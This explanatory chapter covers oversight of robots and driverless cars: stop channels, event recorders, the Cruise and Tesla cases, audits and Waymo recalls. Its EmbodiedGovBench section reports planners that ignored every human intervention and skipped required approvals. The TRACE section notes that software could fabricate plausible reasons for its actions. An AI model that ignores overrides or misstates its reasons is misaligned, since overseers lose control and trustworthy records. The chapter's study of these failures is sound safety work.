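### Protecting the override channel

Anyone who can send override commands can cause the harm that the commands are meant to prevent. Each command should carry cryptographic proof of who sent it, which machine it is for and when it expires, so that the machine can reject forged and expired commands. Ordinary industrial safety messages don't provide all of this. The radio protocol in the Siemens cell uses sequence numbers, time limits and checksums to detect lost or corrupted messages, but a checksum can't prove who sent a message.

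Starting a machine should require stronger proof of authority than stopping it. A stop button on the side of a delivery robot should work for any passer-by, but only an authorised person should be able to restart it. A drone is an exception, since a stranger's command to land could bring it down on a road.

The stop mechanism should also depend as little as possible on the system it stops. A wheeled robot can have a separate circuit that disconnects the motors and applies the brakes even if the main computer has frozen. In the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop command runs on the same computer as the balancing software, so one crash could disable both. A second computer could receive the command, but carrying it out would still require working balance software.

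Emergency stops are rarely used, so a broken one can go unnoticed for months. If a fault is equally likely at any time, the chance that the stop is out of order when someone needs it is roughly

failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A stop circuit that fails on average once in ten years will be out of order 5 per cent of the time if the company tests it once a year, and 0.4 per cent if it tests monthly. The test must continue until the machine is at rest, because a confirmation on the operator's screen may show only that the command was sent. Tests of a walking robot should include stops mid-step and while the robot is carrying something.

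## Recording events and reconstructing an incident

If a delivery robot hits someone while its operator is pressing "stop", an investigator has to find out when the command left her console, when it reached the robot and what the brakes then did. This requires records from both the console and the robot. An *event recorder* is a device or log that keeps the data needed to reconstruct what a system sensed, decided and did. It matters most in a car without a driver, because the car's own data may be the only first-hand account of a collision, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out.

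### What to keep

An investigator needs separate records of what the system sensed, what it inferred and chose, and who was in control.

| Question | Records needed | What an investigator can't tell without them |
|---|---|---|
| What did it sense? | Camera, lidar and radar data, wheel speeds, sensor faults | Whether an object the software never reported was visible |
| What did it infer and choose? | Detected objects, labels and predicted paths; the chosen action; rejected actions and their scores; safety-filter corrections; monitor alarms | Whether the software missed the object or detected it and carried on |
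| Who was in control? | Changes of mode, pedal and steering inputs, remote messages, and when each command was sent, received and carried out | Whether a person or the software made the last decision |

The recorder also has to store the exact software version, the map and the settings, including the thresholds of filters and monitors, because engineers may change all of these within days. When a remote assistant answers a question, the recorder must store the question and the pictures she saw as well as her answer, since an answer like the "No" in Austin means little without them. The log should also include any reasoning trace, but only as another model output, since it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

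All of these records need a common clock. Suppose a car's log shows the brakes engaging at 5.0 seconds past the minute, and the control centre's log shows the operator sending a stop command at 5.2. The car seems to have braked by itself. But if the control centre's clock runs 0.4 seconds fast, she sent the command at 4.8, and the car was probably responding to it. The recorder should therefore measure the offset between the clocks regularly and save it.

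Eight cameras that each produce 10 megabits of compressed video a second fill 36 gigabytes an hour, which is too much to keep indefinitely. Recorders therefore usually overwrite the oldest images continuously and save a stretch of video only when a signal called a *trigger* indicates an incident. If the trigger doesn't fire, or the saved stretch is too short, the evidence is lost.

### The ethical black box

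The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record timestamped sensor data, motor commands, and the robot's internal state, including its decisions and, where possible, the reasons for them. They call the recorder ethical, though it makes no ethical judgements, because they think people can't hold anyone accountable for a robot's accident without finding out how it happened. They point to aviation, where public trust rests partly on open investigations. Winfield and other colleagues later published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots.

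Aircraft investigators work for public bodies with legal powers, and they can usually assume that the airline did not edit the recorder. A robot company may hold the only copy of the data that could make it liable. One protection is to make changes detectable by giving each record a *hash*, a short number computed from the record and from the previous hash:

hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1)

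If someone alters record 500, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. The company could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so someone outside the company needs to receive the latest hash every few minutes. That person learns nothing about the images, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the record.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) extends this idea to groups of robots and AI agents that command one another. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The recorder seals the messages in batches and gives the same hash to the machine's vendor, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator. If someone deletes a message, the deletion can be detected from the other messages that cite it. This does not protect against false data at the source, such as timestamps from a camera whose clock is wrong, or against an insider who signs a misleading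 message with a valid key.

Recorders also collect data about passers-by who never agreed to it. A company can keep records of mode changes and alarms for months because they reveal little about anyone, but it should overwrite street images within hours or days unless a trigger saves them. Some incidents will then come to light only after the images are gone. For example, a person may complain a week after a delivery robot ran over their foot. A button on the robot that lets anyone save the last few minutes of images would help.

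It is harder to decide who should hold the data. A copy on the machine may be destroyed in the crash, and the machine's owner may be unable to read it. The manufacturer can read its own copy but has an incentive to delete it. Keeping both copies, and storing their hashes with a third party, costs little more than keeping one and makes it much harder to delete data unnoticed.

### TRACE

Winfield and Jirotka's hardest requirement is a record of the robot's reasons. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a design called TRACE that records them as part of every decision. Its perception layer links each detected object to the sensors and the region of the scene that support the detection. A second layer builds a graph of what the robot inferred from those objects, such as "aisle blocked". The third records the chosen action, the alternatives and the conditions under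 which the robot would have chosen differently. The last compares the intended movement with the actual one.

In Temel's example, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log records a collision risk of 0.70 and the conditions under which the robot would have acted differently: it would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. An investigator can use such conditions to find a badly chosen threshold without seeing the network's weights.

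Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse, with 100 decisions in each of five situations. He reports that 98.6 per cent of the factors behind decisions could be traced to sensor evidence, and that 98.1 per cent of decisions were reconstructable, meaning that the log held the action, the alternatives and a rationale. The second figure conflicts with his count of 23 failures in 500, which gives 95.4 per cent. He programmed the simulation to cut off the rationale 2 per cent of the time and lose the alternative conditions 2.5 per cent of the time. These faults would produce roughly the lower figure, so the test mostly reproduced the failure rates he had set. Temel estimated the rival methods' scores without running them, and no investigator tried to reconstruct anything from the logs, which he acknowledges.

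A more serious limit is that the records, at 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, are too small to contain camera images. If the robot fails to detect a worker, TRACE has no object to link to any evidence, and the log shows a clear aisle even though every entry is fully traceable. Only the raw sensor data can reveal the missed detection. Temel estimates that even without images, 100,000 robots each making ten decisions a second would produce more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) of records in six months, before compression.

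TRACE also needs the robot's software to supply its objects, inferences and candidate actions, which a modular robot can do but an end-to-end network can't. A program that invented plausible reasons for its movements would score just as well on Temel's measures as one that recorded its real reasons.

### The recorder in the UN driving rules

Cars already have crash recorders, but these typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no recorded data, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025). The British transport research company TRL prepared that report for the government during the drafting of the UN rules. The global rules adopted on 24 June 2026, which include UN Regulation No. 185, require an additional recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving.

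This recorder keeps two kinds of data. The first is a list of timestamped events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* requires it to include switching the automated driving on or off, leaving the operational design domain and falling back to a safe state. Chen and Hynd also list requests for the user to take over, severe system failures and detected collisions. These small entries show who was in control. The second is a detailed series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movement and sensor information. Investigators can use these measurements to compare what the car did with what it should have done.

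The drafters left the rule for images until late. In April 2026 they agreed to require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A May proposal repeated the interval, and the responsible working party adopted a revised version of that proposal before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the recording specifications changed between the April draft and the adopted text, but gives no figures. The drafters' agreement on 7 seconds is well documented, but the adopted interval may differ, so a manufacturer should confirm it in Regulation 185 itself.

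Setting the trigger is difficult for lorries, which may hardly slow down when they hit a cyclist. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, warn that the triggers in existing lorry recorders are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden braking, for instance, happens so often that it would fill the recorder with harmless events. The associations preferred to use a detected collision together with either an airbag-system signal or a new independent trigger. The independent trigger matters because a system can hit somebody without detecting the collision.

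Suppliers also object to storing so much data. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) argues that storing non-essential data would raise costs and complicate vehicles. That is a fair argument against keeping months of routine video, but a weak one against keeping 14 seconds of images per collision.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says authorities must be able to retrieve the data through a publicly documented interface, whether it is stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's display must show when automated driving was switched on and off, though data protection rules may restrict who sees the exact times. The UN's working party for automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the system was driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Review of the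 existing national / regional activities*. Courts may use the data to decide liability, but the drafters did not select the data for that purpose. As of February 2026, the group had not decided whether the storage must survive a fire (GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026)).

### The Cruise crash, record by record

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing an intersection in San Francisco side by side. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

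Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their reports, published in January 2024, explain why the car moved again after correctly stopping. Just before the impact, the software had stopped tracking the woman accurately. It used the inaccurate track to locate the point of contact, and so classified the crash as a side collision. The car was designed to clear the lane after a minor side collision, but would have stayed put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

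The car's left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the drag. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped the second time only because one rear wheel, which was spinning on her leg, was turning differently from the others, and the software treated this as a fault in the car.

| Finding | Record it depended on |
|---|---|
| The Nissan hit her first | The Cruise car's camera video |
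| The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h | Speed log and time of detected impact |
| The software placed the impact on the car's side | Collision-detection output and the object's track |
| The car chose to pull over and did not roll | Planner's commands and the car's driving mode |
| Her legs were visible to a camera | Stored images from the left side |
| The second stop was a response to a wheel fault | Wheel speeds and fault messages |
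| Staff knew about the drag before meeting officials | Emails, chat messages and interviews |

A crash recorder that kept only speed and braking would have shown that the car stopped, drove 6 metres and stopped again. Investigators would have known that the pull-over was wrong, but they could not have told whether the software had failed to register the collision, misread it, or read it correctly and followed a bad rule. They would have needed to know which fault had occurred, because each requires a different repair.

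The length of the recording mattered as well. Minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that ended before the pull-over. During the night, staff obtained a 45-second version that showed the drag. The proposed UN interval of seven seconds after the impact might not have covered the whole drag. Braking from 30 km/h takes a little over a second, and dragging her 6 metres at an average of perhaps 6 km/h takes about 3.5 more, so the interval would have been long enough only if the car had stood still for less than about 2 seconds between braking and dragging her. A recorder should therefore keep saving until the vehicle has stopped for good or somebody has switched it off.

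Cruise had video of the incident but did not tell officials everything it knew. More than 100 employees knew about the drag before the company met officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. At those meetings Cruise tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the pull-over. California's motor vehicle department said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel found poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators but no deliberate plan to deceive them. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so this conclusion deserves some caution.

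Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. The state's utilities commission later fined Cruise $112,500. Cruise settled with the federal regulator for $1.5 million in September 2024, and two months later it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. These penalties total about $2.1 million, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

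### Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise had the crash data and described it incompletely. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disagreed for years about whether the crucial data existed.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which kept Autopilot's cruise control from braking.

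The ordinary crash data could show the car's speed and pedal use, but not what Autopilot had detected. The car had uploaded a more detailed package to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the families' lawyers that it did not have this data. The families' expert recovered traces of the package from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the data on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything.

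The families argued from the recovered data that the software had detected the obstacle ahead but neither warned McGee in time nor braked, which would be a use gap. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted he wasn't watching the road and whose foot had overridden the cruise control. The data could establish what the car registered but not how much responsibility a manufacturer bears for a driver who trusts its system too much.

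On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. With $200 million in punitive damages, the award against Tesla came to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but the award was still not final because Tesla had said it would appeal.

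A hash held by an outsider would have made this dispute much shorter because it would have proved in 2019 that the package existed, although it could not have restored a deleted file.

### Testing a cause by replaying it

Exponent could identify why the Cruise car pulled over because one program passed another a readable value, "side impact". An end-to-end network has no such value, so even a perfect log shows only the input images and the output steering command, not which part of the images affected the command.

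An investigator can test a suspected cause much as in the fallen-tree example, by running the recorded data through the same software again with one thing changed. Suppose a driverless car swerved into a parked van, and she suspects that a reflection on the wet road caused it. These are invented results from 20 replays of each version:

| Replayed data | Swerves |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 of 20 |
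| Reflection removed | 1 of 20 |
| Similar patch of road edited elsewhere | 19 of 20 |
| Parked van removed | 18 of 20 |

The test in the first row has to be run first. If the unchanged recording doesn't reproduce the swerve, the replay is missing something and the other results are meaningless. The third row controls for the editing itself. Together, the results are good evidence that the reflection caused the swerve that evening. They don't show how often reflections cause swerves, which would take a test over many scenes.

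Many policies carry information over from earlier images, so reproducing the original action requires saving that internal memory at the start of the replayed stretch, along with any random numbers the policy used. The recorder also has to log which camera frames arrived late or never reached the network. Du and Chen treat a replay as exact only if the model's weights, the random numbers and the simulated surroundings are all fixed and the replays run one at a time. Running several together can change the order in which a computer adds and rounds numbers, which can change the result. If a company runs the model on someone else's servers, investigators can at best repeat the replay many times and compare how often each result occurs.

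A replay is also reliable only up to and including the first changed command. If the car no longer swerves in the replay, the remaining recorded images come from positions it would not have reached, so investigators need a simulator to test anything after that command.

Removing one cause at a time can also clear everybody. Suppose two AI supervisors each order a robot arm to move while a worker is inside its cell, and either order would have been enough. If the investigator removes the first order, the arm still moves because of the second, and vice versa. Du and Chen therefore look for the smallest set of commands whose removal prevents the harm, sometimes while holding other commands as they were:

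degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (commands removed + commands held fixed)

Here the investigator has to remove both orders to prevent the injury, so each supervisor gets a degree of responsibility of one half. A single order whose removal would have prevented the injury gets 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a total. The method can also count a missing command, such as a halt a supervisor should have sent. Before assigning degrees, the investigator discards commands whose effects never reached the accident.

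Du and Chen tested the method on groups of language models solving school maths problems and on a benchmark of incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. They report about a third as much error as with the usual approach, in which another AI model reads the log and picks out a cause. The method can find only causes that passed through the recorded messages. If one robot blocked another's camera, the messages would not show it, and the investigator would still have to examine the images.

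## Auditing the system and checking that repairs work

Unlike an investigator, who starts from an accident, an auditor looks for faults before they hurt anyone and later checks whether the company has repaired the ones she found.

*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) develops an audit for robots that clean ventilation systems in European hospitals and learn to control themselves by trial and error. Lucaj and van der Smagt also worked on an earlier procedure, described in *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024), which was adapted from the auditing of ordinary computer systems. The example below uses invented figures to follow a hypothetical duct-cleaning robot through this kind of audit.

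### An audit from start to finish

The auditor first decides to audit one software version, working in one hospital's ducts, against a written list of criteria. Timing also matters, because evidence may be unavailable if the audit happens too early or too late. When Benbouzid and colleagues audited the camera software of GARMI, a care robot for elderly people, the project was too new to have produced the records they needed. In their other pilot, the product was almost on the market, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible.

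An auditor has to be independent. A company's own auditors can push engineers to keep better records, but outsiders are more likely to believe an external auditor. The external auditor's contract should allow her to publish unwelcome results. Benbouzid and colleagues tried their procedure only on members of the consortium that developed it, so the pilots don't show how it would work with a company that has something to hide.

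An auditor's access determines what she can find out. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish between information that a developer discloses and experiments that the auditor runs herself. If the developer writes in the manual that the robot stops at a missing duct panel, she can accept that claim or remove a panel and see whether the robot stops.

Next she compares the documents with the robot. Lucaj and colleagues translated legal duties such as risk management and human oversight into audit criteria. For the duct robot, such criteria might look like this:

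| Duty | Question | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Does every listed hazard have a test and a limit? | Picks ten hazards and asks for the results |
| Record-keeping | Can the logs explain a run? | Watches a run, then reconstructs it from the logs alone |
| Human oversight | Can the operator stop the robot in the farthest duct and get it out? | Times several attempts |
| Monitoring after release | Do near-misses reach the people who can change the software? | Follows three past incidents from first report to repair |

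A developer can pass these checks while measuring the wrong things, so the auditor needs some tests of her own. For this robot, the most important ones compare simulation with reality. Robots need so many attempts to learn by trial and error that engineers usually train them in simulation, and *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that researchers seldom report real-world results.

Suppose the robot got stuck in 20 of 10,000 simulated runs, or 0.2 per cent. The auditor then runs it 60 times in real ducts, and it gets stuck three times. If the real rate were also 0.2 per cent, only about one such audit in 4,000 would have three or more failures. The real rate is probably between 1 and 14 per cent. She can't read the cause from the network's numbers, so she varies one condition at a time, such as the dust, a dented joint or the radio signal, and repeats each run. Lucaj and colleagues conclude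 that existing audit methods, designed mainly for software, are insufficient for robots because evidence from simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The auditor should also test whether the people using the system check its recommendations. In the pilot whose product was almost on the market, the software listed recommended settings for a safety-critical component, best first, and an engineer chose one. Benbouzid and colleagues suggested shuffling the list in trial runs. An engineer who still picks whatever is at the top is not checking the recommendations.

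The auditor can use interviews to find out whether the organisations involved agree on who is responsible for what. Lucaj and colleagues name this as a particular difficulty with robots. Suppose the duct robot tears a filter and dust blows into a ward. The manufacturer expects the cleaning firm to stop the robot. The cleaning firm expects the hospital to switch off the fan, and the hospital's engineers don't know that a robot is in the duct. The auditor will discover this only if she asks each organisation separately. The remedy is to name one person who can stop both the robot and the fan.

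For each fault, the auditor's report should give the evidence, the person who must repair it, the deadline, and the test result that would show it has been repaired. She then repeats the failed tests on the repaired robot. Benbouzid and colleagues also want the report to list what will trigger the next audit, such as a date, a new place of use or a build-up of complaints. For a robot, the list should include software updates.

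Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped both compliance and the system itself when it began early in development. Their framework has been applied to one real case, which can't show whether audited robots cause fewer accidents.

### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

Most robot benchmarks score only whether the robot finishes its task. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), by the team that designed the runtime governance layer, proposes a benchmark for whether people can govern the robot. The benchmark has seven dimensions: using only permitted skills, coping with changed conditions, recovering from failures, following the rules in a new setting, handling software upgrades, responding to human override, and leaving complete records.

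In one example, a kitchen robot looking for a mug must get a supervisor's approval before opening a cabinet. If it opens the cabinet without asking, it fails the test even if it finds the mug.

The researchers ran four planning programs through 125 simulated household scenarios. The governance score, which has a maximum of 1, is the average of the scores for permissions, recovery, upgrades and accountability.

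| Planner | Tasks completed | Governance score | Human interventions obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks actions it can probably carry out | 89.6% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Aims only to finish the task | 89.6% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Writes its own code to combine skills | 88.0% | 0.64 | 40% |
| Aims to finish the task, with governance checks | 69.6% | 0.94 | 100% |

In the 25 scenarios in which a person intervened, the two planners that never obeyed completed every task, while the planner with checks always obeyed and completed 52 per cent. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have given the two planners that ignored people the higher scores.

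The planner with checks scored high partly because of how the experiment was designed. The researchers gave it a component for most of the problems in the test, such as a permission checker and a version checker, and they also wrote the rules that determined the right answers. Two of its rivals were simplified imitations of published systems. All four planners scored above 0.99 for recovery, including one that blindly retried, so that part of the test can't distinguish good recovery from bad. The experiment also didn't test the move from simulation to a real site, which was the duct robot's main problem.

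Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in real use. An auditor can use their scenarios but shouldn't treat the score as evidence that a robot is safe.

### Duties in the EU and under the UN rules

The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices* sets out two conditions that make AI in a product high-risk. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU laws or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. The Act also lists some high-risk uses separately.

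Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 72, providers must keep checking that the system complies after it is sold. *ARC-2* (2026) proposes a way for robot operators to do this, by specifying which changes to monitor and how to respond to each.

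None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet, because a reform called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

The reform also changes which law mainly governs AI in machinery. In June, when the reform was still a proposal, Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026) explained that the EU's Machinery Regulation would become the main law for AI in the machines it covers, so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of rules. The duct robot is probably one of these machines. *Bringing AI legally compliant into practice*, about a project of the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, notes that the Machinery Regulation introduces new requirements for safety-related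 AI and self-learning systems in January 2027. These include recording data about safety-related decisions and, for autonomous mobile machines, giving a supervisor a way to stop them remotely. A manufacturer that complies can still be liable for harm, and Sidley points out that the EU's revised product liability law treats software as a product from December 2026.

Cars were already outside most of the AI Act because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 now provide a common basis for approving driverless cars. They require a *safety management system*, a company's organised way of finding, tracking and correcting hazards throughout the life of its vehicles. UN News reports that this system must be audited. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, monitor its cars on the road and report how they perform.

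According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the negotiations, the rules rely more on these three elements than on fixed tests with pass marks. This suits software that changes every few weeks, but it also means a weak approval authority could accept a well-written safety case for a poor car. The FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

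### Approval, self-certification and permits

The UN adopted two versions of its rules because countries regulate vehicles differently. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A parallel technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, which would have to write it into their own law.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards and can order a recall if it finds one that affects safety. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the areas where they may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission must also approve passenger service,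 according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

The argument for approval before sale is that a company must convince someone it doesn't employ before it exposes the public to its cars. But an approval covers only the car as it was when assessed. Waymo's school bus fault was in software releases from August 2025 onward, nearly five years after the company opened its driverless service to the public. An authority that had approved the original car would have had to examine later updates to catch the fault.

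Self-certification lets companies release improvements, including safety repairs, without waiting for official approval. It also lets a regulator with few staff concentrate on the cars that go wrong. But the public bears the risk of undiscovered faults, and the company usually decides when a repair is finished.

Permits let a state restrict a service on one kind of road and leave the rest running. California adopted rules for such restrictions in April 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), apparently a repost of another outlet's article. The main drawbacks are that a permit applies only in the state that issued it and that companies face different rules in each state.

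### The school bus repair

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. The company said it had already improved its software and would make further changes.

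Waymo finished installing another update on 17 November. Three days later the Austin school district, which had by then documented 19 illegal passes, asked the company to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused and had received its twentieth citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

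Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished the update. This kind of software recall records a defect and its remedy but does not take the cars off the road. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the cause from the filing. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could drive on because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In the terms of the hazard analysis, the car ended the stop too soon.

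Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this area, though his statement gave no figures for school buses. The company also said nobody had been hurt.

The violations continued, and Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The one on 12 January 2026 followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, so a better rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented it. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall worked, which covers 2,895 cars and will also examine the causes of the later incidents.

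Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Interpreting the lack of citations requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered since March.

### The construction zone repair

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and its engineers knew that freeways would bring new problems. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

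CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo cars failed several times to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May 2026. On 18 May seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June.

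The recall filing, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, gives two possible reasons for a car entering a construction zone. The car might not recognise the zone, which is a detection gap, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If it recognises the zone and enters anyway, that is a use gap, and better recognition would not help.

After a software update, the cars returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix on 29 July. On 5 November three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and officers had to block it with their vehicles.

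On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. A spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The restriction has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

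According to Potter, Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, and said it was working with California officials to resume them. It continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

The burden of proof differs between the two cases. NHTSA has to establish whether the school bus repair failed, and the cars keep running in the meantime. In California, Waymo has to show that its construction zone repair works before its cars can return to the freeways, which gives the company a much stronger reason to produce evidence quickly.

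### How to verify a repair

To check a repair, engineers first have to reproduce the fault. As with a replay, the old software has to fail the test, or the new version's success doesn't show that the repair worked. Each suspected cause needs its own test. For the freeway fault, one test would present construction zones that are hard to recognise, and another would present an obvious zone together with a hazard that the car could avoid by driving into the zone.

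The new software then has to handle cases that differ from the original ones. For construction zones, these could include barrels instead of cones, night work, a closed ramp and a lane that closes as the car arrives. Someone outside the repair team should write some of these cases and keep them secret until the test, because engineers can otherwise adjust the software until it passes the cases they already know.

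Some cases should test for new faults caused by the repair. The school bus fault came from a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses, so a repair that removed the feature might leave cars blocking them. A car that has learned to stop for cones might stop in a live freeway lane for a single cone that has fallen off a lorry.

The company should set the pass mark before it sees any results, because otherwise it can always describe the remaining failures as isolated. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* notes that the AI Act also requires testing against metrics defined in advance. By the rule of three, the number of encounters without a failure needed to pass is about 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate.

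Suppose the old software illegally passed one stopped school bus in 500. After 1,500 encounters without a violation, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen. If it must show a tenfold improvement, to one in 5,000, it needs 15,000 encounters without a violation, or about 24,000 if there is one violation. Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, so the company could record this many encounters within weeks or months of an update, provided that it can identify the stopped buses in its recordings.

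After release, the company has to watch for the fault to return. It should track how many times the system encounters the relevant situation rather than how many months pass, since a summer without school buses doesn't test a repair for school buses. Outside groups should also keep records. In Austin, the school district kept its own record of violations, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of them came after Waymo had told the district about a fix. Highway crews and police could report construction zone incursions in the same way.

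Until the repair has passed, the company should restrict the cars where the fault matters. It can then lift the restriction one area at a time and restore it automatically if violations exceed a preset limit. Waymo restarted its freeway service in one city first, but the new incursions happened in California.

The best argument against restrictions is that they can make people less safe overall. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so keeping them off Austin's roads for eight hours a day could put some passengers into more dangerous cars. This is a serious objection to a broad and lengthy ban but a weaker one to a narrow ban, and the children at the bus stop did not choose to take part in a test of the repair. In the meantime, Waymo could also have used a cruder rule that kept the car stopped until the school bus drove away. That would sometimes hold up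 traffic, but it would not depend on the car or a remote assistant correctly judging that the lights were off.
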